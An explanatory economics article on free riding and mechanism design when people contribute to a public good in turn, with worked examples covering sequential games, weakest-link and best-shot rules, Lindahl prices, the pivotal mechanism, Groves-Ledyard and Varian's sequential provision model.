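# Free riding and mechanism design when people contribute to a public good in turn

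## Public goods, free riding and the order of moves

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including people who paid nothing toward it, and one person's use leaves no less for the others. Street lights and flood walls are examples. Since nobody can keep non-payers from benefiting, each person has a reason to let the others pay. Economists call it free riding when someone pays less than they otherwise would because others' contributions will provide the good. In *Public Goods*, Cowen describes a fireworks show that is worth ten dollars to everyone within sight of it. People can watch from their windows without paying, so few will hand over the ten dollars, and the show may not take place despite strong demand.

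In the simplest models everyone decides at once. In practice people often pay one after another, and later contributors can see what others have already given. Crowdfunding usually works this way, and governments now use it for conservation. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) cites the "Fund Your Park" scheme of the US National Recreation and Park Association and the "Threatened Species Collection" in the Australian state of Victoria. Late contributors to such a scheme can check whether it still needs money, while early ones can only try to work out how later people will respond to a gift or a refusal.

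Economists ask whether a group ends up with the efficient amount of the good and who pays for it. An outcome is efficient when total benefit minus total cost, added up over everyone, is as large as possible. The investments that achieve this are called the first-best, and economists often imagine a planner who could simply order people to make them. An efficient outcome can still have one person paying for everything. Real planners can rarely give such orders, so they choose a mechanism, a set of rules that fixes what people may do and who pays or receives what as a result. Examples include a tax and a promise to return everyone's money if a fundraising drive falls short.

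### Three players in line

Game theorists solve games of this kind by backward induction. They work out the last mover's best choice in every situation that player could face, then use those choices to work out the best choice of the player before, and so on back to the start. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' at every point the game could reach. Empty threats don't affect the outcome, because nobody expects a player to carry out a threat that would leave that player worse off.

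Suppose three players, Ann, Ben and Cara, move in that order. Each sees the earlier choices, pays either 1 or nothing, and cares only about their own payoff.

Suppose every payment returns 0.5 to each of the three, including the payer. One payment costs 1 and creates 1.5, so it is efficient for all three to pay. If they did, each would gain 0.5. Cara decides last. Paying costs her 1 and returns 0.5 whatever is already in the pot, so she keeps her money. Ben knows that his choice won't change hers, so he would also lose 0.5 by paying, and he keeps his money too. Ann reasons the same way. Nobody pays and everyone gets 0. If only Ann paid, she would lose 0.5 and Ben and Cara would gain 0.5 each. If Ann and Ben both paid, they would break even and Cara would gain 1.

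CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes a public goods game in which four farmers decide at the same time whether to contribute to an irrigation project. Contributing costs a farmer $10 and raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. If two others contribute, one farmer, Kim, makes $14 by contributing and $16 by staying out. Staying out is $2 better whatever the others do, so self-interested farmers contribute nothing and make nothing, though each would make $22 if all four contributed. Having the farmers decide in turn would not help, because the gain from staying out would still be $2 whatever the others chose.

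Now suppose the good is worth 2 to each player if at least two of the three pay, and nothing otherwise. Cara pays only if exactly one person has paid before her, because she then gives up 1 to get 2. If nobody has paid, her money would be wasted, and if both have, the good is already provided. Ben anticipates this. If Ann has paid, he declines and lets Cara make the second payment, which gives him 2 instead of 1. If Ann has declined, he pays, because otherwise the group cannot reach two payments. Ann therefore gets 1 if she pays (Ben declines, Cara pays) and 2 if she declines (Ben and Cara both pay), so she declines. The payoffs are 2 for Ann and 1 each for Ben and Cara. The outcome is efficient because the group gets a good worth 6 in total for 2, the least that will provide it.

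Cara would like to announce in advance that she will never pay. If Ann and Ben believed her, they would both have to pay and she would ride free. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', but they are not subgame perfect. Once one payment is in, Cara would give up a gain of 1 by keeping her word, so Ann has no reason to expect her to keep it. *Introduction to Games of Sequential Moves* (Paravantis, 2018) teaches a similar game from a textbook by Dixit and Skeath, in which three neighbours want a street garden and it takes two of them to build it properly. The first mover has the advantage in that game too.

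Finally, suppose the good requires all three to pay. Cara pays if both of the others have, since she then gets 2 for her 1. Ben, knowing this, pays if Ann has. Ann pays because both will follow, and everyone gains 1 overall. Nobody can free ride, because one refusal leaves everybody without the good. If the three decided at the same moment, there would also be an equilibrium in which nobody pays because each expects the others to refuse, but moving in turn removes it.

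Ann takes a risk because she contributes before she knows what the others will do. If she thought that each of them would follow independently with probability 0.7, the chance of both following would be 0.49 and her expected benefit would be 0.98. That is less than the 1 she would contribute, so she would keep it. This risk is the central difficulty of joint projects that yield benefits only when finished.

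Both all-or-nothing games are cases of a general game in which *n* players move in turn and the good requires *k* payments. If the good is worth more to each player than a payment costs, the first *n* − *k* players decline and the last *k* pay, because each player pays only if later players could not reach the target without that payment. In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) ran an experiment with five players and a target of three, so in theory the first two should keep their money and the last three should pay. Groups whose members moved in turn, with full information about earlier choices, did significantly better at securing the good than groups whose members decided privately. In a second experiment, groups did better when players saw only earlier refusals than when they saw only earlier contributions. One possible reason is that a player who sees two refusals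 knows that a third would prevent the group from securing the good.

In the two-of-three game the late players bear the cost, and in the all-must-pay game everyone shares it. The cost can also fall on early players. According to *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, people who know they are early in the order want to contribute to induce others to cooperate, while those who know they are late want to free ride on earlier contributions. This requires some later player who responds to a contribution by contributing too, which Ben and Cara never do when each payment returns only half to them. Whether early or late contributors bear the cost depends a lot on what each person sees and on whether money already paid can be refunded, but the first thing to settle is how contributions combine.

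### How contributions combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions, and described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when there is a single prize that anyone's effort might win. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators, and illustrated them with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's one wall depends on the total work of its builders, efforts add up. If the wall's lowest point decides the battle, the weakest-link rule applies. If there are several walls and only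 the highest matters, the best-shot rule applies.

In Varian's model, person *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, so person *i*'s expected payoff is *P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. *P* is a success rate, which is the probability that a project, or one step of it, succeeds as a function of what people invest.

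Suppose a wall holds with probability *P*(*F*) = *F*/(1 + *F*) and two households live behind it. Dora values its holding at 9, Eli at 16, and a unit of work costs either of them 1. One more unit of *F* raises the probability by about 1/(1 + *F*)². Under the sum rule, Dora, acting alone, would build until 9/(1 + *F*)² = 1, which gives *F* = 2. Eli would build until *F* = 3. A planner who counted both benefits would build until 25/(1 + *F*)² = 1, which gives *F* = 4. When the two decide at once, Eli builds 3 units and Dora builds none, because one more unit would be worth only about 0.56 to her.

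Under the weakest-link rule, neither household gains by building higher than the other. Any equal level from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium, and of these both households prefer 2, the level at which Dora stops. The planner now needs two units of work to raise the lowest point by one, and so stops where 25/(1 + *x*)² = 2, at about 2.54 units per household.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to the sum rule, with the household that has the most to gain doing everything. In this example that is only one of two equilibria. In the other, Dora builds a wall of 2 units and Eli builds nothing. He cannot add to her wall, and building his own wall of 3 units would cost him 3 and raise the probability of holding from 2/3 to 3/4, which is worth only 1.33 to him.

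| Rule | What the households do on their own | Probability the wall holds | What the planner wants | Probability the wall holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Eli 3, Dora 0 | 0.75 | 4 in total | 0.80 |
| Weakest link | 2 each, at best | 0.67 | about 2.54 each | 0.72 |
| Best shot | Eli 3, Dora 0; or Dora 2, Eli 0 | 0.75 or 0.67 | 4 from one of them | 0.80 |

Under the best-shot rule, the first mover can contribute nothing and leave the other player to provide the good. The first mover can do the same under the sum rule, where Varian shows that moving in turn never raises provision above its level under simultaneous moves and can lower it.

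Group size also matters. Suppose identical people each value the wall at 4 and can work at a cost of 1. Under the sum rule they build 1 unit in total whatever the size of the group, while the planner wants 3 units from a group of four and 5 from a group of nine. Under the weakest-link rule, 1 unit each is both the best equilibrium and the planner's choice for any group size. When people differ, Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because the person with the highest cost sets the level. Hirshleifer concluded that the weakest-link rule considerably moderates underprovision and that the best-shot rule aggravates it. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

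Laboratory tests support the ranking. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people move in sequence and, as the theory predicts, found the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The theory is less accurate about who pays. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, paired students at random for 14 rounds, no two of them more than twice, in games where each unit of the public good cost ten cents. Backward induction predicts the same outcome for the sum and best-shot games: the first mover buys nothing and earns $1.14, and the second buys 8 units and earns $0.35. Over the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot pairs reached exactly this outcome, against 17% of pairs playing the sum game in turn. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people depart from a lopsided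 equilibrium when another outcome is both more equal and better for the person who is losing out. Such outcomes exist under the sum rule because two people can split the contributions, whereas under best shot the smaller contribution is wasted.

Varian's three rules leave out the threshold good, which yields nothing until total contributions reach a set level. When each person can only pay or not pay, a threshold good is a best shot if one payment is enough and a weakest link if everyone must pay. The two-of-three game lies between them. Varian also assumes decreasing returns, meaning each further unit of effort raises the success rate by less than the one before. Under the sum rule this encourages free riding, because every unit Eli builds makes Dora's next unit less useful. With increasing returns, an early investment makes a later one more worthwhile, much as Ann's payment does when all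 three must pay. For example, if the success rate were the square of total investment, for totals between 0 and 1, the first 0.5 invested would raise it by 0.25 and the next 0.5 by 0.75.

The best remedy also depends on the rule. Varian shows that under the sum rule it is enough to fine the person with the lowest cost of effort the amount that the others lose whenever the system fails. Dora and Eli have equal costs, so the planner can pick Eli and fine him 9 if the wall falls. He then has 25 at stake and builds the efficient 4 units. If Dora receives the 9 as compensation, she no longer loses anything when the wall falls, but this does no harm because she was not going to build anyway. Under the weakest-link rule, compensating her would do serious harm, because her stretch of wall may be the lowest. For that case Varian proposes a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care,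 here about 2.54 units, and only someone who falls short of it pays for the other's loss. Building to the standard is then best for each household as long as the other does so. But to set the fine or the standard, the planner or the court must know what the wall is worth to each household and what the work costs, and the households may have reasons not to tell them.

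## The classic mechanisms, from Samuelson to Groves and Ledyard

Between the 1950s and the 1970s, economists worked out how far a planner can get people to reveal what a public good is worth to them, and what the planner must give up to do so. They started by defining the efficient amount of the good.

In 1954, Paul Samuelson gave the standard condition for the efficient amount of a public good. At that amount, everyone's marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. A person's marginal benefit is the most they would pay for one more unit, and the marginal cost is what it costs to produce that unit. The benefits are added because each unit serves everyone. Two people can't eat the same slice of bread, so each person should keep buying bread until their own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

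Suppose that one more unit costs 10 and that the marginal benefits add up to 12. The planner could charge each person a little less than their marginal benefit, collect the 10 and leave everyone better off, so the amount was too small. If the marginal benefits add up to 8, the planner could produce one unit fewer, and the 10 saved would more than compensate everyone for the loss. *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) derives the condition by making one person as well off as possible without harming a second person or exceeding what the economy can produce. The result is MRS₁ + MRS₂ = MRT, where MRS₁ and MRS₂ are the amounts of private goods that the two people would give up for another unit of the public good, and MRT is the amount the economy must give up to produce it. For Dora and Eli's wall, the planner stops at 4 units, where another unit is worth 0.36 to Dora and 0.64 to Eli and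 costs 1.

Samuelson did not think a market or a vote could find this amount, because people can free ride by hiding what the good is worth to them. Hammond quotes his summary in *The Economist as Social Physician*: "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it." Samuelson raised the idea of training people to report honestly, but a planner could not count on them to do so.

### Lindahl prices and large groups

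The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had proposed that each person pay a personal price per unit equal to their own marginal benefit. Dora's price would be 0.36 and Eli's 0.64. At those prices both want 4 units, and their payments of 1.44 and 2.56 cover the cost. Economists call this efficient outcome the Lindahl allocation. Subsidies can sometimes bring it about when people pay in turn.

But the planner has to learn the prices from Dora and Eli. If Dora says that the wall is worth nothing to her, the planner builds 3 units and charges Eli for all of them. Her payoff is then 6.75, compared with 5.76 if she tells the truth. Eli now pays the full cost of each unit and wants exactly 3, so he has no reason to lie. They end up where they would have been without a planner. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, show that people generally understate their benefits under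 such a scheme and that the group gets too little of the good. People do this because a lower report cuts their price on every unit and reduces the amount only slightly.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of the efficient amount of a public good, as happened with the identical households building a wall together. Someone who pays for a unit receives only their own share of the benefit, which is a small part of the total in a large group. Olson expected large groups to need compulsion, or private rewards for contributors, unless one member gained enough to provide the good alone, as Eli does. His argument fits goods whose total is the sum of everyone's contributions, but not weakest-link goods.

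### The pivotal mechanism

In 1961 William Vickrey described a payment rule that gives people a reason to report honestly what a private good is worth to them. According to Tideman and Tullock's *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976), Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later arrived at similar rules without knowing of each other's work. Under these rules, each person pays for the effect of their own report on everyone else.

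Suppose a project costs 90 and Fay, Gus and Hana will each pay 30 if it goes ahead. It is worth 50 to Fay, 30 to Gus and 25 to Hana. Each reports a value, and the planner goes ahead if the reports add up to at least 90. For each person, the planner then works out what the decision would have been if only the other two people's reported values and cost shares had counted. Someone whose report changes the decision is pivotal, and pays a tax equal to the loss that the change causes the others.

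| Person | Value | Cost share | Net benefit of the other two | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 50 | 30 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gus | 30 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Hana | 25 | 30 | 20 | 0 | −5 |

The values add up to 105, so the project goes ahead. Gus and Hana together would lose 5 from it, so the planner would have cancelled it without Fay, and she pays a tax of 5. The project would still have gone ahead without Gus or without Hana, so neither of them pays a tax.

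To see why nobody gains by lying, write *S* for the net benefit of the others, as they report it. If *S* is negative and the project goes ahead, person *i* receives *v*ᵢ − *c*/*n*, the value less the cost share, and pays a tax of −*S*. If *S* is positive and person *i*'s report stops the project, person *i* pays a tax of *S*. In both cases, going ahead instead of cancelling changes person *i*'s payoff by

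*v*ᵢ − *c*/*n* + *S*.

Person *i* therefore wants the project exactly when this sum is positive. The planner goes ahead when the same sum, with the report in place of the true value, is at least zero. An honest report makes the planner's test the same as the person's own for every value of *S*, so honesty is best whatever the others report. Economists call such a strategy dominant.

Fay gets the same result from any report of 35 or more. If she reports less, she gives up a gain of 15. If the project were worth only 33 to her, she could still get it approved by reporting 50, but she would pay 35 in all. Hana could stop the project by reporting less than 10, but she would pay a tax of 20 to avoid a loss of 5.

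Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, designed the tax for goods that come in any amount. The planner assigns each person an arbitrary share of the cost, and people report their marginal benefit at every amount. Suppose Dora and Eli are each assigned half. If Dora accepted her share, Eli's report would lead the planner to build 4.66 units of wall. Her report reduces this to 4. She pays 2.04, which is half the cost of the larger wall (2.33) less a rebate of 0.29. The rebate is the cost saved by building the smaller wall minus the benefit Eli loses. Eli's report raises the amount from 3.24 units to 4, and he pays 2.06. Together they pay 4.10 for a wall that costs 4.

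Clarke points out that the surplus of 0.10 would vanish if the assigned shares matched the marginal benefits at the efficient amount, which would give the Lindahl allocation. Tideman and Tullock suggest hiring an official to guess these shares and reducing the official's pay by a multiple of the surplus. The official may not use people's earlier reports, because otherwise people would understate their benefits now to get a lower share later.

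### Waste, refusal and collusion

Fay's tax of 5 has to leave the group, because returning it would give the others a reason to underreport. If the planner returned it in equal parts, each person would get 1.67, and Hana could gain by reporting 10 instead of 25. The reports would still add up to 90 and the project would go ahead, but Fay's tax would rise to 20 and Hana's share of it to 6.67. If Gus also underreported, giving 15, the total would fall to 75 and the group would lose a project worth 105.

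No refund rule avoids the problem entirely. In the 1970s Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that if a rule always leads to the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy, it must pay each person the others' net benefit from the decision, plus an amount that the person's own report cannot affect. For example, suppose a project for two people costs 60 and is worth either 0 or 60 to each. Its net gain is 60 if both value it and 0 otherwise. For the payments to balance, the two extra amounts must add up to minus this net gain. The first person's extra amount is *a* if the second reports 0 and *A* if the second reports 60. The second person's amounts, *b* and *B*, depend on the first person's report in the same way. When at most one person values the project, balance requires *a* + *b* = 0, *A* + *b* = 0 and *a* + *B* = 0, which together imply *A* + *B* = 0. But when both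 value it, balance requires *A* + *B* = −60, so no choice of amounts balances the payments in every case.

Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, state the result for any cost and any number of people. They also cite a proof that, among rules that make honesty the best strategy and need no outside money, no other rule does at least as well as the pivotal mechanism in every case and better in some. Bengt Holmström found a similar conflict in teams that share what they produce.

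The waste is small when the group is large. Clarke calculates that with more than ten people, and assigned shares that are off by about 10%, the surplus is at most 0.05% of the cost. Tideman and Tullock estimate that a vote of all Americans on the federal budget of the 1970s would raise about $2,000 in these taxes. They suggest that pairs of communities could exchange their surpluses. But a tiny tax means that one report hardly ever matters, so people have little reason to study the question or report at all.

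Hana's loss of 5 is a different problem, because she would be better off outthe group and the mechanism works only if the planner can make her take part. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied decisions that need everyone's consent when each person alone knows what the decision is worth to them. They proved under mild conditions that the probability that the group agrees to an efficient decision goes to zero as the group grows.

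Suppose a project costs 20 per person and is worth either 10 or 40 to each person, with equal probability. In a large group the average value is close to 25, so the project is almost certainly worth its cost. People who value it at 10 will not agree to pay more than 10. People who value it at 40 can claim to value it at 10 and will very probably still get the project, because one report almost never changes the decision. The planner therefore can't charge them much more than 10 either, and the group raises only about half the cost.

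The proof that honesty is best also assumes that people choose their reports separately. Suppose a project costs 90, split equally among three people, and is worth 31 to each of two of them and nothing to the third, so the planner should cancel it. If the first two agree to report 90 each, neither is pivotal, because the other's report is enough to carry the project. They pay no tax and gain 1 each, while the third person loses 30. Clarke expected side deals to reduce the surplus without changing the amount of the good. That would happen if Fay paid Gus to report 35, which would remove her tax, but the pact in this example gets a project built that should be cancelled. Tideman and Tullock find that the gain to each member of a coalition grows with the square of its size less one. They think coalitions are harder to organise when people vote on several questions at once.

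### Settling for an equilibrium

Leonid Hurwicz had proved that no rule can always be efficient and balance the budget if each person has a dominant strategy, a best report that stays the same whatever the others report. To balance the budget, Groves and Ledyard therefore require only that the reports form a Nash equilibrium, in which each report is a best reply to the others.

Each person *i* sends the planner a number, *m*ᵢ, which is the amount they want to add to what the others have asked for. It can be negative. The planner provides the sum of the requests, *y*, at a cost of *q* per unit. With equal cost shares, person *i* pays

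*qy*/*n* + (γ/2) × [((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*m*ᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²],

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and the variance of the other people's requests and γ is a positive number that the planner chooses. The first term is a share of the cost. The second is a charge for asking for much more or much less than the others, minus an allowance that grows with the disagreement among the others. With three or more people, the charges and allowances cancel exactly.

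When a person asks for one more unit, their payment rises by *q*/*n* plus γ times the gap between their request and the average request. In equilibrium, this increase equals their marginal benefit. Across everyone, the gaps add up to zero, so the marginal benefits add up to *q*, which is Samuelson's condition.

Suppose a unit costs 30 and the marginal benefit at amount *y* is 21 − *y* for Fay, 15 − *y* for Gus and 12 − *y* for Hana. The three marginal benefits add up to 30 at 6 units. With γ = 1, the equilibrium requests are 7, 1 and −2, an average of 2. Fay's next unit costs her 15, which equals her marginal benefit: 10 for her third of the unit cost, plus 5 because her request is 5 above the average. The payments are 76.50 for Fay, 40.50 for Gus and 63 for Hana, and they add up to the cost of 180. Hana's total benefit is only 54, so she loses 9 and would still rather stay out.

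Hana's request of −2 is best for her only because the others have asked for 8 in total. She has to know the mean and variance of their requests, or find the equilibrium by trial and error. Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, proved that such equilibria exist, so the efficiency result is not vacuous. Vernon Smith tried a simpler version with small groups and a procedure for adjusting requests, and the groups quickly reached the efficient amount. In a very large economy, people might never reach the equilibrium.

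### Reports made in order

Both mechanisms assume that everyone reports at the same time. Apt and Estévez-Fernández studied the pivotal mechanism when people report in turn and hear the earlier reports. Suppose Fay reports 50, Gus then reports 30, and Hana goes last. She can see that any report of 10 or more will get the project approved. If she reports 90 instead of 25, the decision and her own payoff stay the same, but her report and Gus's now cover their two cost shares without Fay's. Fay's tax disappears, and no money has to be thrown away.

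Apt and Estévez-Fernández explain in *Sequential mechanism design* that when everyone reports at the same time, no one can be sure that a false report will leave the decision unchanged, so honesty is the only safe choice. They give a strategy that stays safe when people report in turn and expect later reports not to depend on their own. Each person reports honestly as long as the running total, including their own value, is below the cost. The person whose value brings the total up to the cost reports the full cost, and so does everyone after them. The exception is the last person, who reports zero if their value would still leave the total short.

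In their own example a project costs 300 and is worth 110, 80 and 110 to three people. When all three report honestly, the first and third pay a tax of 10 each. When they report in turn and follow the strategy, only the third pays 10. If the person who values the project at 80 goes last, nobody pays a tax. Apt and Estévez-Fernández prove that some order always removes all the taxes, because at least one person is not pivotal, and it is enough to put that person last. In the case of Fay, Gus and Hana, any order works if Fay is not last. But a planner who does not know the values can't choose such an order, and a bad order can leave a large tax. With values of 60, 70 and 250, in that order, the third person pays a tax of 70 out of a total net gain of 80.

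Hana also gains nothing by sparing Fay, since reporting 10 would raise Fay's tax to 20 and cost Hana nothing. Apt and Estévez-Fernández therefore call their strategy altruistic, because it is what people would choose if they cared about others' payoffs when their own were not at stake.

An early reporter who expects this altruism can exploit it. Suppose the project is worth 50 to Fay, 20 to Gus and 10 to Hana, so the planner should cancel it. Fay goes first and reports 90. Gus and Hana see that the total has passed the cost and report 90 too, as the strategy prescribes. The project goes ahead, Fay gains 20 without paying a tax, Gus loses 10 and Hana loses 20. If Gus and Hana had reported honestly, Fay would have paid a tax of 30 and lost 10 overall. Clarke warned in 1971 that a leader can gain at the expense of a follower whose report depends on the leader's. Followers can protect themselves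 by reporting truthfully regardless of what the leader reports.

The Groves-Ledyard rule can also be inefficient when someone goes first, because its efficiency proof assumes that people take the others' requests as fixed. In the example with requests of 7, 1 and −2, suppose Fay announces her request before Gus and Hana choose theirs. She knows that if she asks for less, they will ask for more. Her best request is then about 3.67, and the group gets 4.57 units instead of 6. Fay's payoff rises from 31.50 to 38.64, but the group's total payoff falls from 54 to about 51.

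In all these cases the planner hears from everyone before spending any money. When people pay in turn, an early contributor's money may be spent before the later ones report. The planner can't work out a pivotal tax then, because nobody yet knows what the decision would have been without the early contributor. The pivotal and Groves-Ledyard rules therefore apply to a series of payments only if all the reports come first. Samuelson's condition and the Lindahl allocation describe an efficient outcome regardless of who pays first. Olson's argument is weaker when people pay in turn, because a contribution that later people can see may change what they do, as Ann's did when the good needed all three payments.

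Mailath and Postlewaite's limit also holds when people pay in turn toward a project that needs everyone's consent. If some order of payments could beat it, a planner could beat it too by asking people for their values and then playing the game for them, which the limit rules out. The conflict with budget balance is narrower, arising only when honesty has to be a dominant strategy. Apt and Estévez-Fernández cite rules by Matthew Jackson and Hervé Moulin (1992) in which people move in turn and the payments balance. Honesty is not dominant under those rules, but the efficient project comes about in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

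## Paying in turn toward a good that grows with every contribution

When no planner collects reports, people who pay in turn can respond only to the gifts they see. Hal Varian analysed this case in working papers from 1989 onwards and published the analysis in 1994. In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian 1990), two people each divide their money between private spending and a public good. Under the sum rule, the amount of the good, *G*, grows with every gift. Each person knows what the good is worth to the other.

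Suppose Iris values the good at 10 ln *G* and Jon at 8 ln *G*, where *G* is the total contributed and ln is the natural logarithm. Each person's payoff is this value minus what they give. The next unit is worth about 10/*G* to Iris and 8/*G* to Jon, so its value falls as the total grows. If each were the only contributor, Iris would stop at 10 units, where another unit is worth exactly the 1 it costs, and Jon would stop at 8. These amounts are their stand-alone contributions.

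When the two decide at the same time, Iris gives 10 and Jon gives nothing, just as Eli built the whole wall and Dora built none. Jon giving 8 and Iris giving nothing isn't an equilibrium, because another unit would then be worth 1.25 to Iris and she would add to Jon's gift.

Now suppose Iris goes first and Jon sees her gift before he chooses his own. If she gives less than 8, he brings the total up to 8, so if she gives 3, he gives 5. Up to 8 units her money only replaces his, so her best gift in this range is zero. If she gives more than 8, she pays for the whole good herself, and her best gift is 10, for a payoff of 10 ln 10 − 10, or 13.03. Giving nothing earns her 10 ln 8, or 20.79, so she gives nothing and Jon gives 8. The group ends up with 2 fewer units than when they decide at the same time.

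| Arrangement | Iris gives | Jon gives | *G* | Iris's payoff | Jon's payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.03 | 18.42 | 31.45 |
| Jon first | 0 from Jon, then 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.03 | 18.42 | 31.45 |
| Iris first | 0 | 8 | 8 | 20.79 | 8.64 | 29.43 |
| Efficient amount | 18 between them | | 18 | depends on the split | depends on the split | 34.03 |

The efficient amount is 18, where the two marginal benefits, 10/18 and 8/18, add up to the cost of a unit. Both orders fall well short of it, and the shortfall is larger when Iris goes first. Varian concludes that a group wanting more of the good should have the person who values it least move first.

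Iris's advantage depends on her being unable to give later. Once Jon has given 8, she would gain about 0.23 by adding 2 more units. If Jon expected her to do that, he would give nothing and leave her to provide all 10. Announcing that she won't contribute is not enough, so either the rules must stop her from giving later or she must already have committed her money elsewhere.

Going first also doesn't help someone who values the good far more than the other person does. If Jon valued it at only 3 ln *G*, he would stop at 3 units, and Iris would get 10 ln 3, or 10.99, by leaving it to him. She would do better to give 10 herself. Varian finds that, with logarithmic values, the first person pays for everything if the second person's value is less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the first's. Iris would therefore pay for everything if Jon valued the good at less than about 3.68 ln *G*.

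The economist James Buchanan called a similar problem the Samaritan's dilemma. An older generation can save for retirement or spend everything, and a younger generation then decides whether to support it. If the young would rather pay than see the old starve, the old can spend everything and rely on them. The old can do this because they move first, even though they care more about their own retirement than the young do.

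### Why the total never rises

The same conclusion holds for many other kinds of preferences. If Iris went first and gave more than she does when both decide at once, Jon would give the same amount as before or less. But she had already decided against a larger gift when she took Jon's as fixed, and a larger gift is no more attractive if his shrinks. So she never gives more when she goes first.

If Iris gives less, Jon may give more, but his increase is no larger than her cut. To Jon, her gift is like extra wealth that has already gone to the good, and he can keep some of the benefit for himself by cutting his own gift. As long as a richer Jon would want more of the good as well as more for himself, he cuts his gift by less than she gives, so the total falls when she gives less. The total can also stay the same, as with the logarithms. Iris gives the same or less when she goes first, so the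 total is also the same or lower.

Wealth doesn't matter in the logarithmic example, because Iris and Jon want the same amount of the good however rich they are. Suppose Kay has 70, Leo has 50, and each wants to spend half their means on the good and keep half, counting the other's gift as part of their means. If they decide at the same time, Kay gives 30 and Leo gives 10, so the good totals 40 and each keeps 40. If Kay goes first, she gives only 10. Leo then counts his means as 60, wants 30 units of the good and gives 20. The total falls from 40 to 30, but Kay keeps 60 instead of 40.

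In this example, if the government takes 5 from Kay and gives it to Leo, Kay contributes 5 instead of 10 and Leo contributes 25 instead of 20. The good still totals 30, and each of them keeps as much as before. Varian shows that a transfer changes neither the total nor what each person keeps whenever both people contribute and the transfer is smaller than the contribution of the person who loses money. If only one of them contributes, a transfer to that person raises the total.

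### Bidding to go first

Iris and Jon both prefer to go first, so a group might auction the position. Varian proves that when two people value the good similarly, the one who values it less, as Jon does here, bids more.

Iris gets 20.79 if she goes first and 13.03 if she goes second, so she would pay up to 7.77 to go first. Going first saves her the 10 units she would otherwise give but leaves her with 8 units of the good instead of 10, a loss worth 2.23 to her. Jon gets 18.42 if he goes first and 8.64 if he goes second, so he would pay up to 9.79. He saves the 8 units he would otherwise give and also gains 1.79 from having 10 units of the good instead of 8. Each bids to free ride on the other, and Iris is the better one to free ride on because she provides more.

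Jon's maximum bid exceeds Iris's by 2.02, and the group's total payoff is also 2.02 higher when he goes first than when she does. The two differences are equal because each person's maximum bid is what they gain from going first instead of second. The auction therefore selects the order that is better for the group, although the group still gets only 10 units out of an efficient 18.

### Uncertainty about the other person

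So far Iris has known exactly what Jon would do. If she is unsure how much he values the good, she may give something, but less than her stand-alone contribution. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Jon values the good at 2 ln *G* and a 20% chance that he values it at 12 ln *G*. In the second case he will bring the total up to 12 as long as she gives no more than that. Each unit she gives beyond the first 2 therefore adds to the total only 80% of the time. She gives 8 units, the point at which 0.8 × 10/*G* equals 1.

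If Iris had known Jon's value, she would have given 10 in the first case and nothing in the second, and the total would have averaged 10.4, compared with 8.8 under uncertainty. Varian's general rule is that the first person gives until the marginal benefit, multiplied by the probability that the second person would not have provided that unit anyway, equals the cost. What Jon knows about Iris makes no difference, because he responds to the gift he sees.

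This comparison takes the order of giving as fixed. If nobody knows the others' values and everyone gives at once, someone who values the good highly has to guess what others will give and holds back in case they turn out to be generous. If that person instead gives late and sees that nobody has contributed, there is no need to guess, so they give the whole amount themselves. Bag and Roy (2008), in *On Sequential and Simultaneous Contributions under Incomplete Information*, identify conditions under which giving in turn raises a larger expected total than giving at once, despite the incentive to free ride on later contributors. Their result holds for any number of people who care only about the total amount of the good.

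A fundraiser can announce gifts or keep them secret. Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert (2025), in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, find that secrecy best limits free riding by people who value the good little, while announcing gifts best limits it by people who value the good highly. The fundraiser raises the most money by announcing gifts when high values are common or far above the low ones, and by keeping gifts secret otherwise. Charities also have other reasons to announce their first gifts.

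### Subsidising each other's gifts

When both people know each other's values, they can reach the efficient amount without a planner. Varian adds a step before the giving, in which Iris and Jon simultaneously name the share of the other's gifts that each will pay. They then see both shares and simultaneously decide how much to give.

A contributor can gain by subsidizing someone else's contributions. Without a subsidy, Iris gives 10 and Jon gives nothing. If she offers to pay slightly more than 20% of whatever he gives, each unit costs him slightly less than 0.80, so he wants slightly more than 10 units. Iris wants only 10, so he provides everything. She pays about 2 instead of 10 and gets slightly more of the good.

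Jon can do the same. If he offers Iris even a small subsidy in return, she wants more units than he does and provides all of them, while he pays only the subsidy. Neither set of offers can be an equilibrium, because whoever is contributing would rather subsidise the other a little more.

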